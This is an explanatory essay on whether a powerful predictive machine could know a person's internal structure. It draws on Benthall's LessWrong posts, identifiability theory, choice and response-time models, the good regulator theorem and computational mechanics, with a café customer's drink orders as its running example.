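# Can a powerful predictive machine in principle know the internal structure of a human mind?

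## What does the question ask?

A predictive system takes in information about something and assigns probabilities to what it will do next. Weather models do this for the atmosphere, and language models do it for text. A Predictor is any system that does this for a person, forecasting what she will do or say, such as what she will buy or decide. Her internal structure is whatever lies between her inputs (what reaches her senses) and her outputs (what she does and says). The question is how far a Predictor's forecasts could ever reach, and whether a Predictor that made them perfectly would thereby know her internal structure. It involves philosophy, statistics and neuroscience.

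Sebastian Benthall asked the question in this form on the web forum LessWrong, under the user name sbenthall. His post, *prediction and capacity to represent* (sbenthall, 2014), sets two conditions that an agent, meaning anything that acts, must meet for others to predict it. The agent must be observable, which means that the predictor has collected data the agent gives off. It must also have a knowable internal structure, which means that there is something inside and that the predictor has the capacity to represent it. Benthall thought that people cannot represent one another very well, and that their unpredictability is what makes them free. He wrote that computers of the day could already model the inside of a worm, and that the same might become true of humans as predictive systems grow stronger. He ended by asking whether our internal structure is "in principle knowable by this powerful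 machine".

Commenters objected that one can often predict a black box without knowing what is inside it. His follow-up, *more on predicting agents*, opens with "I stand corrected" and no longer requires a knowable internal structure, only the capacity to model the agent with sufficient accuracy. Under the 2014 wording, anyone who predicted you well had by definition represented your internal structure, which the new wording does not require. Good predictions are therefore no longer enough to answer the first post's closing question.

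The follow-up suggests defining "sufficient" by a threshold on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is its predicted probability. Suppose Maria goes to a café every afternoon and orders tea nine times out of ten and coffee otherwise. A predictor that gives tea a probability of 0.9 scores 0 bits, which is perfect, though it may be unable to tell on which afternoons she will order coffee. A predictor that gives tea 0.8 scores about 0.05 bits, and one that gives it 0.5 scores about 0.53. The follow-up also allows for a measure based on how useful the predictions are.

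### A game with polynomials

The same follow-up includes a toy case in which "capacity" has an exact measure. An agent acts according to a polynomial, a sum of multiples of powers of some input x. The highest power is the polynomial's degree. The agent's polynomial has degree k, and the predictor can hold polynomials up to degree j. A predictor's representational capacity is the range of models it can hold and run, which j measures in this case.

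Suppose the agent answers any number x with x² + 2x + 1, so that k = 2, and suppose the predictor can represent only straight lines. It might draw a line through the answers to 0 and 1, which gives 3x + 1, or it might collect five answers and compute the line with the smallest total squared error, which is 6x − 1.

| Input | Agent's answer | Line through two answers | Best line for five answers |
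|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 121 | 31 | 59 |

More observations do not help, because a straight line can meet this curve in at most two places. The best line for inputs from 0 to 4 misses by at most 2. The best line for inputs from 0 to 10 is 12x − 14, which misses by 15 at both ends. A line can still be accurate enough over a narrow range. For inputs from 0 to 1, the line 3x + 1 is never wrong by more than a quarter. A user who needs only that range and can tolerate that error has an adequate predictor, even though it is built on the wrong kind of model.

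Now suppose the predictor can hold quadratics. Two answers, 1 for input 0 and 4 for input 1, don't determine the agent's polynomial, because 3x + 1 + c·x(x − 1) gives both answers for any number c. At input 2 this formula gives 7 + 2c, which could be anything. A third answer, 9 for input 2, forces c = 1, so the polynomial is x² + 2x + 1. Three noise-free answers therefore settle all the rest, provided that the agent's polynomial is at most quadratic. A predictor with the extra capacity to hold cubics needs a fourth answer if it has no independent information about the degree of the agent's polynomial.

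According to the follow-up, the predictor can in principle succeed perfectly when j is greater than k, and will mostly run into cases where it errs when j is less than k. The post does not cover j = k, but equality is enough, since this agent required a capacity of only 2.

Predicting every answer in the game correctly still doesn't settle how the agent calculates them. The agent may square the input, double the input, and add the two results and 1. Or it may add 1 to the input and square the sum. On input 3, the first method goes through 9 and 6 to reach 16, and the second goes through 4. The two versions of the agent are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that their outputs agree for every possible input, so no number of answers could tell them apart. Statisticians call something identifiable if unlimited, noise-free evidence of a given kind fixes it uniquely. Here the answers make the curve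 identifiable, but not the calculation behind it.

The game also shows why "more powerful" is an ambiguous phrase. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper against the idea that a machine could make itself vastly more intelligent by rewriting its own program, listed four things on which prediction depends: how exactly the system computes, how fast it computes, its prior (the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data) and the data themselves. He worked from Bayes' rule,

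P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D. The straight-line predictor is the case where P(H) is zero for every curve, and zero times anything is zero, whatever D contains.

Benthall argued that exactness and speed have limits, since no system can compute the rule better than perfectly or faster than its hardware permits. He also held that a system cannot intelligently improve its own prior. This is true by his definition of a prior, which includes any bias the system did not learn from data, but an engineer could still build a successor with a wider range of models. His points about data are stronger. A system has to interact with what it studies to get more data, so a more powerful machine does not automatically have more observations of a person. More data is also not always better, since a thousand of Maria's weekday orders could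 mislead a forecaster about her Sundays.

### Four meanings of "inside"

The polynomial agent's only internal structure was an order of operations. A person has much more, and people describe it in at least four ways. Maria's order at the café can illustrate all of them. At four in the afternoon, the waiter asks what she would like, and she orders tea.

One can describe her internal structure as a mechanism, meaning the procedure that leads from the waiter's question to her order. She might follow a rule of no coffee after three, which she breaks now and then, or she might have no rule and weigh the drinks each day against the hours left until bedtime. The two procedures could produce the same orders, just as the two calculations produced the same curve.

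One may describe the mind's internal structure as the brain's wiring and state, meaning which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and what each is doing when the waiter speaks. Maria's sister might follow the same procedure with different cells and connections, so knowing the procedure would not be enough to determine the wiring.

Most people would instead describe Maria's beliefs and desires. She believes that coffee this late will keep her awake, and she wants to sleep. Another customer with the same habit might think coffee is harmless at any hour but dislike what this café serves. Philosophers call what a belief or desire is about its content. The content of Maria's belief is the effect of late coffee on her sleep.

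Lastly, there is Maria's experience, or what it is like for her to smell the coffee at the next table and taste the tea. Someone who knew her procedure, neurons and beliefs could apparently still wonder how the tea tastes to her. Philosophers disagree about whether that person would be missing a real fact.

These four things may overlap, or one may turn out to be another under a different name. But a machine that could know one of them does not automatically know another, and anyone who claims that it does needs to give an argument.

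What a machine could learn about any of them also depends on what evidence it can get. Behavioural access means evidence limited to what goes into a person and what comes out. Maria's replies count as outputs, so the waiter can ask her why she chose tea or offer her a decaffeinated coffee. The offer helps to test her reason, because a customer who fears a sleepless night might accept it, while one who dislikes the coffee here probably would not. Internal access means evidence from recording, mapping or altering the parts inside, for example with electrodes, a scanner, or a drug that silences a group of cells. If two accounts of Maria agreed about her reply to every possible offer and question, only internal access could decide between them.

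"Know", like "inside", is unclear, since it can mean predict, represent or explain. Predicting Maria means giving good probabilities for her orders, which a tally of her past orders may be enough to do. Representing her means having a model whose parts correspond to parts of her, at one of the four levels. Such a model can be correct but useless for forecasting if it takes a week to compute what she will order this afternoon, so the follow-up to the 2014 post also counts a predictor's speed, relative to the agent's, as part of its capacity. Explaining her order means giving the reason for it and being able to work out what she would have ordered without that reason. For example, she would have ordered coffee if she'd had no work the next morning. The tally of past orders doesn't help to explain her order in this sense. A complete working copy of her brain in a computer would represent her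 wiring and might predict her orders very well, but its owner could still be unable to explain any of them.

### What "in principle" sets aside

The words "in principle" set aside cost, time and present technology, so a method counts even if it would take a million years or a computer the size of the moon. It must still obey the laws of nature and use only the kind of access the machine has been given. If a machine can observe only Maria's behaviour, making it larger doesn't let it observe her neurons.

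The classic picture of a predictor without practical limits comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of every being in it, and can analyze all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or the future. Laplace applied this to people too. He wrote that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that a will that chose differently in two exactly similar situations would be an effect without a cause.

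Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined, though astronomy offered a feeble idea of it. Edmond Halley, for example, had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) fairly complains that popular accounts stop at the all-knowing intellect, when Laplace was leading up to a case for probability. He went on to say that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance.

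Later writers named the intelligence Laplace's demon. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, split its abilities into computational omniscience (it can calculate any later state from any starting state, as fast as one likes), dynamical omniscience (it knows the true law by which one state follows another) and observational omniscience (it knows the true starting state). They also distinguish a model that is missing a number from a model of the wrong form. Data can supply a missing number, but no choice of numbers will perfect a model whose form is wrong. The quadratic predictor with only two answers was missing a number, while the straight-line predictor had the wrong form.

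A model whose form is nearly right may also be inadequate. Frigg and colleagues took a simple model of fish in a pond, in which r, the density of fish as a share of the maximum, becomes 4r(1 − r) a week later. They stipulated that a slightly different law was the true one. Its results after one week never differ from the model's by more than 0.005. They ran both forecasts from the same 1,024 possible densities. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but after eight they had almost nothing in common, and the model gave high probability to densities that did not occur. Both laws are chaotic, which means that small differences grow fast. The model would have stayed accurate for longer in a system where differences grow more slowly. The example doesn't show which sort of system a person is, but a short test of a Predictor is weak evidence that its accuracy is "sufficient"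 for a longer forecast.

The phrase "in principle" can also be read in two ways, because the present might determine the future without there being any way to compute the future from the present. In *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, Longley separates these two notions of determinism and gives simple examples in which whether a physical theory is deterministic in the second sense depends on the notion of computability used. Whether physics and logic would allow Laplace's intelligence to exist is a separate question, and the idea is a useful standard even if they would not.

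Laplace's intelligence, however, starts with the position of every particle in Maria's head. It has unlimited internal access, so it never has to infer what is inside her head from what she orders. Even if it could succeed, that would not be evidence that a machine that only watches and questions people could do as well. A list of particle positions also has no labels for her belief about coffee or the taste of the tea. The ideal predictor for behavioural access has unlimited capacity and speed, and it has every answer Maria would give to any question anyone could ask her, but it has no measurements from inside her skull.

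## How does "unknowable" differ from "not enough data"?

A machine that has watched Maria for a week may have seen too few afternoons to estimate how often she orders tea. Another year of watching would provide enough data for that, but no amount of watching would show why she orders tea if someone with different reasons would always order the same drinks.

Engineers and biologists who fit models to measurements have separate names for these problems. The polynomial game illustrated structural identifiability, which concerns what perfect, unlimited data could determine. Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström introduced the term in 1970. Because structural identifiability doesn't depend on real measurements, one can often check it with algebra before running an experiment. In one model of how the body controls blood sugar, for example, two parameters affect the measurements only through their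 product, so values of 2 and 6 fit as well as 3 and 4, however long one measures. Practical identifiability concerns whether the data someone actually has, with their gaps and errors, narrow the quantity enough.

Andreas Raue and colleagues described a way to diagnose both problems in 2009. An analyst fixes the quantity at one value, adjusts the rest of the model to fit the data as well as possible, records how good the fit is, and repeats this for other values. If the fit is equally good at every value, the quantity is structurally unidentifiable. If one value fits best but the fit hardly worsens as the quantity rises without limit, the quantity may be structurally identifiable, but the data are insufficient to set an upper limit on it.

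### Strong liking or steady choosing

Suppose Maria's café also sells hot chocolate, and the waiter keeps a record of which she picks when he offers her that or tea. Economists and psychologists often model such choices with the logit formula, which gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are how much she likes each option, and β is her consistency. When β is zero, she picks at random, regardless of her preferences. As β grows, she gets closer to always picking the option she likes more. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference between uA and uB, so very different people can have the same probability of choosing tea.

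| Consistency (β) | Liking for tea minus liking for hot chocolate | Product | Probability of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.731 |

The top row could describe a woman who loves tea but orders absent-mindedly, and the bottom row could describe one who barely cares but acts on the slightest preference. We couldn't tell them apart from any number of choices between tea and hot chocolate.

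The product itself is structurally identifiable, because each value of it gives a different probability of tea. But a short record may not be enough to estimate it well. If Maria has picked tea five times out of five, the product could be very large or close to zero, since someone who picks tea 55% of the time picks it five times in a row about once in twenty tries.

A standard formula gives the number of choices needed for a good estimate. Each choice carries p(1 − p) units of information about the product, where p is the probability of tea. When the product is 1, that is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.1966 units. After n choices the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is about 1/√(0.1966n). For a standard error of 0.1,

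n = 1 / (0.1² × 0.1966) ≈ 509.

At one order a day this takes about seventeen months, and halving the error takes four times as long. A lopsided preference is harder to measure. If Maria picked tea nine times in ten, each choice would carry only 0.09 units, and she would have to make about 1,111 choices. A million choices at the original rate would determine the product to within about 0.002, but the machine still couldn't choose between the rows of the table.

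Liking has no natural unit, so an economist can treat the value of β as a convention, set it to 1, and measure liking in whatever units result. This is harmless if the only aim is to describe Maria's choices at one time. But a difference in β and a difference in liking would look the same in the orders, so no one could tell from them whether Maria likes tea more than her sister does, or whether a sleepless night made her less fond of tea or just more careless.

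Choices do determine some facts about liking. If the product is 1 for tea against hot chocolate and 2 for tea against lemonade, and β is the same in both cases, then Maria's preference for tea over lemonade is twice as strong as her preference for tea over hot chocolate, because β cancels when one product is divided by the other. But even the direction of her preference depends on assuming that β is positive, because someone with the opposite likings who reliably picked what she liked less would make the same choices. This problem affects any attempt to infer desires from behaviour.

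The waiter could also raise the price of tea until Maria orders it only half the time. If that takes an extra €2, her preference for tea is worth €2 to her. He has then measured her preference in euros, but he can't learn from her choices how much she likes a euro.

### What response times add

The logit formula also assumes that Maria's likings vary symmetrically around their averages from day to day. Without an assumption like this, a machine could learn even less from her choices. Suppose that on six afternoons out of ten she likes tea more by 1 unit, and on the other four she likes hot chocolate more by 3 units. She usually orders tea, but her average preference for tea over hot chocolate is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so on average she prefers hot chocolate. A machine that assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude that she prefers tea on average.

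Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that the time people take to choose can solve this problem. People tend to decide faster when the difference in liking is larger, so Maria should order hot chocolate quickly on the days when she strongly prefers it. An earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), states the condition as

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every time t,

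where p is the probability of choosing A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices that the person makes within time t. If this holds, her average liking for A is at least as high as for B, whatever the shape of the daily variation. The condition is equivalent to A being at least level with B at every cut-off time.

| Orders out of 100 | Within 1 second | Within 2 seconds | In total |
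|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Hot chocolate | 10 | 25 | 40 |

If tea also leads at every cut-off between and after these, Maria prefers tea on average. If hot chocolate had led by 30 to 5 among the orders she placed within a second, we couldn't use the condition to tell which drink she prefers on average, because tea would still lead in total.

The argument relies on larger differences producing faster decisions. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite a large body of laboratory evidence for this and some from outside the laboratory, such as journal editors taking longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close. Response times in a café would be harder to interpret, since Maria might take longer over an unfamiliar drink just to read its description. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition still recovers the right preference with extra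 random variation in response times, provided that liking varies symmetrically and can take any value, and that the extra variation is unrelated to liking. Reading time for one particular drink does not meet the last requirement.

Response times can also replace an assumption in forecasting. Suppose Maria picks tea over lemonade with probability 0.9 and hot chocolate over lemonade with probability 0.8, but has never chosen between tea and hot chocolate. Her odds against lemonade are 9 to 1 for tea and 4 to 1 for hot chocolate, so the logit formula gives odds of 9/4 to 1 for tea over hot chocolate, a probability of 0.69. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a forecast without the logit formula, assuming only that the daily variation is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair. They find the time by which Maria has placed 62.5% (which is 1/(2 × 0.8)) of her orders for hot chocolate over lemonade,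 then multiply 0.9 by the share of her orders for tea over lemonade that were faster than this. If that share is 77%, the forecast is again 0.69. They note that someone who already accepts the logit formula and has plenty of choice data gains nothing from response times.

Benkert and colleagues show why none of this yet separates strong liking from high consistency. Let G(x) be the probability that the difference in liking, tea minus hot chocolate, is at most x on a given day, and let c be the function that turns the size of that difference into a response time. The probability that Maria orders hot chocolate within time t is then G(−c⁻¹(t)), where c⁻¹(t) is the size of difference that takes exactly t to decide. The data determine only this combination of G and c. If Maria takes 2/|x| seconds to decide, an order after two seconds means a difference of 1 unit. If she takes 4/|x| seconds, it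 means 2 units. If we double every liking, halve β and switch from 2/|x| to 4/|x|, every order and every response time remains equally probable.

An analyst who knew c exactly could recover all of G, and with it both liking and consistency, but c would have to come from something other than Maria's orders and their timing. Without c, the analyst can learn only properties that stay the same under every possible stretching of the scale. These can still be interesting. Benkert and colleagues used survey answers and their response times to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. They found the data compatible with this and clearly rejected the opposite.

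A more detailed theory of how people decide can make more of the mind's structure knowable. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices, a running tally starts at zero and wanders until it hits an upper barrier at B (tea) or a lower one at −B (hot chocolate). Its average speed towards tea, μ, reflects how much Maria prefers tea, and B reflects how cautious she is. With the size of the random wandering set to 1, she picks tea with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2μB)) and takes (B/μ) × tanh(μB) seconds on average. If she is cautious and mildly prefers tea (μ = 0.5, B = 1), she picks it with probability 0.731 and takes 0.92 seconds on average. If she is less cautious and prefers tea more strongly (μ = 1, B = 0.5), the probability is the same but the average time is 0.23 seconds, so timing her choices distinguishes the two cases. But if speed, barrier and wandering all doubled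 together, neither the choices nor the times would change, and all of this assumes the model is right.

### How far away is the nearest rival?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, offer a general measure of what evidence can establish about how a system works. They take a claim, such as "Maria picks tea more often than not", and consider every mechanism that would make it false. D* is the information distance from the real mechanism to the nearest of these rivals. If D* is zero, no amount of evidence of the given kind can establish the claim. If it is above zero, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

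log(1/α) / D*

trials. A trial is one round of setting the system up, letting it run and recording something. The symbol α is the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance itself is

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

Here θ is the real mechanism and θ′ is a rival mechanism under which the claim is false. Each a is an experiment the investigator can run, wₐ is the share of trials given to it, and Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its results if θ is the mechanism. The KL divergence this time uses natural logarithms. The minimum picks out the rival hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism. The maximum picks out the division of trials among experiments that makes even this rival as easy to distinguish as possible.

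Suppose Maria's probability of choosing tea is 0.731, and the claim is that she chooses it more often than not. The closest alternative is that she chooses it exactly half the time. The divergence between the two is 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.111. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.00, so establishing the claim takes at least 3.00/0.111, or about 27, choices. This is far fewer than 509 because the claim is only about which side of one half her probability is on.

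Now suppose Maria is the person in the middle row of the first table, and the claim is that she likes tea more than hot chocolate by over half a unit. The claim is true of Maria but false of the person in the bottom row, who has the same choice probabilities. The divergence between them is zero, so D* is zero. Any procedure that asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true, even after observing a million choices.

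He and colleagues also built two small networks that look alike from outside, each with four units that can be on or off. In the recurrent network, where signals travel in loops, each unit takes input from the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the feed-forward network, signals travel down a chain, and each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output unit two steps later.

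The two networks can be compared using 2p − 1, which measures how far a unit that is right with probability p beats a coin flip. These values multiply from input to output. In the recurrent network, the product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155, because the starting states of the other three units each enter twice and cancel out. In the chain, two copying steps give 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability 0.578 in both networks.

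The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has zero. Integrated information measures how much a system's workings would suffer from the least damaging way of cutting it into parts. If the experimenter can only set the input and read the output at this delay, D* is zero for the claim that the recurrent network has any integrated information. Recording one interior unit, even with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, brings the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches those odds after about four trials.

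The two networks limit behavioural access less than they may seem to, because their outputs match after two steps but not after one or three. An experimenter who could also vary the delay could tell them apart from outside. He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart whose outputs match at that delay, but each match they construct depends on a particular delay or recording. Finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, make it easier to study whether testing at every delay would reveal the internal structure.

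Systems can also develop different internal structures without anyone designing them to. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 became perfectly accurate. They then looked for the smallest group of units in each network that carried the answer. To test a group, they replaced its activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly. A group counted if this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

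Incomplete internal access can fail in the same way. Suppose a recording of the four-unit recurrent network covers three units for one step and misses the fourth. The fourth unit's reliability then has no effect on the recorded results, and networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits produce identical data. Any method that gives a correct range 95% of the time for every network must include both extremes in its range at least 90% of the time. The range must therefore be at least 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials are recorded. The integrated information of a four-unit system cannot exceed 1.21 bits.

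Recording the same three units a step later helps, because by then the fourth unit has influenced them. But if two units in a five-unit network are unrecorded, recordings of any length depend only on the product of those two units' fidelities (their 2p − 1 values), just as Maria's choices depend only on the product of liking and consistency. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand, even once, is enough to distinguish networks with the same product.

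A claim can also be knowable in principle but require too many trials to test in practice. Integrated information can jump suddenly when a network changes slightly. He and colleagues studied the claim that it exceeds 0.5 bits in networks close to such a jump. The true value stayed near 0.89 bits, but D* was 0.594h², where h is the network's distance from the jump. For α = 0.05, the minimum number of trials is about 3,150 at h = 0.04 and about 12.9 million at h = 0.000625. In their simulations, the actual number was 8 to 14 times the minimum.

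These trial counts apply only if the system stays the same from trial to trial. A network can be reset, but Maria will remember the last 508 offers of hot chocolate, which separately limits how much data anyone can collect about a real person. The networks with exact values of D* are also tiny. The theorem applies to systems of any size, but using it requires finding the nearest rival, and nobody can list all the brains that would make a given claim about Maria false.

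### Sorting claims that a mind is unknowable

When someone says that a machine could never know some fact about a person, it helps to ask what would let the machine learn it. More of the same data might be enough, the machine might need a new kind of data or a larger model, or it might be unable to learn the fact whatever it is given.

| What would help | Sign that this is the case | Example |
|---|---|---|
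| More of the same data | Several answers fit so far, but only one would fit unlimited data of this kind | How often Maria picks tea, after five orders |
| A new kind of data | Two answers would fit unlimited data of this kind but predict different results for another kind | Whether the four-unit network is a loop or a chain |
| A larger model | The best fit keeps missing, however much data arrives | A straight-line predictor facing a quadratic agent |
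| Nothing | Two answers fit every kind of evidence that could exist | Whether liking is "really" 1 or 2, if every measure of it doubles too |

Anyone who says that new data would help should be able to name the data and show that the rival answers predict different results. Saying that a brain scan would settle the question is not enough, because a recording that misses the relevant unit may not distinguish between the rival answers.

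A machine that can represent more possible explanations of a person's choices may need more kinds of evidence to reach a conclusion. Under the logit formula, with β positive, Maria's choices can establish that she prefers tea on average, but only because the formula assumes that her likings don't vary in a lopsided way. If the machine allows for that possibility, no number of choices can establish her average preference, and it also needs response times or some other evidence. Considering more explanations does reduce the risk that the machine reaches a false conclusion because it left out the true one.

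It is hard to show that no evidence could decide between two descriptions, because they would have to agree on every kind of evidence, including kinds nobody has invented yet. Failing to think of an experiment that would separate them is not enough. If they do agree on all possible evidence, they may describe the same fact in different units, in which case the machine is missing nothing. Or there may be a real fact that leaves no trace in any evidence, as some philosophers hold about experience. Forecasts can also fail because of pure chance. If Maria's choice on a given afternoon is partly random, no evidence from beforehand would remove the uncertainty, but if it depends on how she slept, the waiter could find that out by asking her.

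## Does predicting a person require knowing what is inside?

Benthall gave up his claim about internal structure because of the comments on his post, which raised different objections. One commenter wrote that you can know birds will migrate at certain times of the year while knowing nothing about their insides. Benthall asked whether something outside the birds makes them migrate. Much of the cause is presumably inside them, but a calendar predicts the migration as long as conditions don't change. If a scientist kept them under lamps that imitated midsummer all year, someone with only a calendar wouldn't know whether the birds would still try to leave in autumn.

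Another commenter, Ilya Shpitser, wrote that internal structure is about causality, while prediction needs only a good statistical model of the observations. Richard Kennaway answered that this is true only if you never interact with the agent. Suppose Maria usually orders tea when she wears a scarf, because cold weather leads to both. A waiter can predict her order from the scarf, but lending her one on a warm day wouldn't make her want tea. To predict the effects of his own actions, he needs to know what causes what, and he may not be able to learn that from a record of what tends to occur together.

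The user ChristianKl replied to Kennaway that one can have a causal model of which inputs produce which outputs without modeling the internals. Another user gave the example of his car, saying he knew that pressing the gas pedal makes the engine go and that skipping oil changes makes things break, but he could not build or repair an engine. ChristianKl added that a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing that it works through the pathway its designers had in mind. Kennaway thought this was just a wrong model of the insides that happened to predict correctly.

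In the polynomial game, ChristianKl is right, because no question can distinguish the two versions of the agent. But Kennaway's point holds for actions that bypass the inputs. If a drug made the agent's squaring step return its input unchanged, then on input 3 the version that squares first would answer 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, and the version that adds 1 first would answer 4. Similarly, predicting what a drug or an electrode will do to Maria requires a model of her insides, even for someone who can already predict her reply to any question.

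A commenter called Dagon suggested thinking about size instead. The smallest perfect model of a person may be the person herself, or her internal structure may be redundant enough for a smaller model to match everything she does. Benthall agreed. A third possibility is that a perfect predictor has to be larger than the thing it predicts.

### Does control require a model?

The best-known argument that controlling a system well requires modelling it comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, devices that act on a system to keep some outcome steady. They claimed to prove that the best and simplest possible regulator must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that its parts correspond to the system's parts, and concluded that making a model is necessary.

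They proved something more modest. Suppose Maria's café has a heater with three settings, and the room stays at 20°C if the heater is on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and off in hot weather. A perfectly successful heater follows this list. If there were also a fourth setting that heats exactly as much as low, a heater that switched at random between the two on mild days would be just as successful but needlessly complicated. The theorem is that once we exclude such needless complications, the regulator's action depends only on the state of the system. The "model" is the list that pairs weather with settings, and it contains nothing about how heat leaves a room. Success also means only that the outcome varies as little as possible, so a heater that kept the café at a steady 5°C would count.

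John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, said in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. People who make a model usually have to reconstruct things they can't see, whereas the regulator in the theorem can simply react to a state it is shown. Another critic on the forum, in *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result correct but trivial.

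Wentworth also proved a stronger version, in which the regulator gets only partial evidence about the system and has to store a summary of it before being given one of many possible tasks. Suppose the waiter has watched Maria for a month and can leave one note for a colleague. One word is enough if the colleague will only have to decide whether to put out a teapot. But if he might have to do any of a thousand things, and the best way to do each depends on a different fact about her, the note has to cover all those facts. Wentworth showed that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest adequate summary contains the probability of every state the system could be in, given the evidence. Such a summary is much closer to what we would normally call a model than the heater's list is.

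However, the regulator has to model only what affects its tasks. If every task concerns what Maria will order, it needs to model her neurons only to the extent that they affect her orders. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves another version of the theorem, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies that interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

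### What a perfect forecaster has to remember

James Crutchfield, a physicist who later wrote a commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, helped develop a theory that applies directly to prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out how much of the past a forecaster needs to keep. They put two pasts in the same causal state if

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

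for everything that could follow. A forecaster can safely forget which of these two pasts occurred. But if two pasts give different probabilities, a forecaster that treats them alike will be wrong after at least one of them. So every perfect forecaster has to distinguish the causal states, and Shalizi and Crutchfield showed that distinguishing only these gives the smallest representation that still predicts perfectly. They call it an ε-machine. Despite their name, causal states are defined only by forecasts, and nothing in the definition mentions what causes what.

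Suppose that when Maria feels free to choose, she picks tea or coffee with equal probability. Whenever she picks tea, she resolves to have it again the next day, and after that she is free again. Her teas between coffees therefore always come in runs of even length. The first example in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) is a sequence like this, called the Even Process.

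A forecaster can predict Maria's orders as well as possible by counting the teas since her last coffee. If the count is even, she is free and orders tea with a probability of 0.5, and if it is odd, she is certain to order tea. A forecaster that remembers only yesterday's order does worse. After a tea, it gives tea a probability of 0.75, when the right figure is either 0.5 or 1. On the KL measure, its forecasts are worse by about 0.21 bits a day. Remembering a week of orders isn't always enough either, because seven teas in a row can leave it unclear whether the count is even or odd.

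Here prediction does require modelling, because the best forecaster must contain something that switches whenever Maria's resolution does. Travers and Crutchfield also prove that for any ε-machine with finitely many states, an observer's doubt about the current state almost always shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. But the forecaster's count would be the same if Maria made no resolutions and the café gave her a voucher for a second tea instead. The count tracks only whether she is free today, not what that freedom consists of.

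Suppose Maria's habit is slightly different. When she is settled, she orders tea and has an even chance of being restless by the next day. When she is restless, half the time she orders tea and stays restless, and the other half she orders coffee, which settles her. She still has only two internal states, but a tea order no longer reveals whether her mood has changed, so the forecaster has to work out how likely it is that she is restless.

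| Teas since her last coffee | Chance that she is restless | Chance of coffee today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 0.455 |

After n teas, the chance of coffee is n/(2(n + 1)). This is different for every n, so each count is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. Travers and Crutchfield call this example the Simple Nonunifilar Source. "Nonunifilar" means the output does not always reveal which state the system moves to.

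Maria's mood takes one bit to record. The forecaster's count takes about 2.71 bits on average, according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). That paper also extends causal states to systems that respond to inputs, as people do. The gap can be much larger. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes a three-state generator with uncountably many causal states, which means that even an endless numbered list could not include them all.

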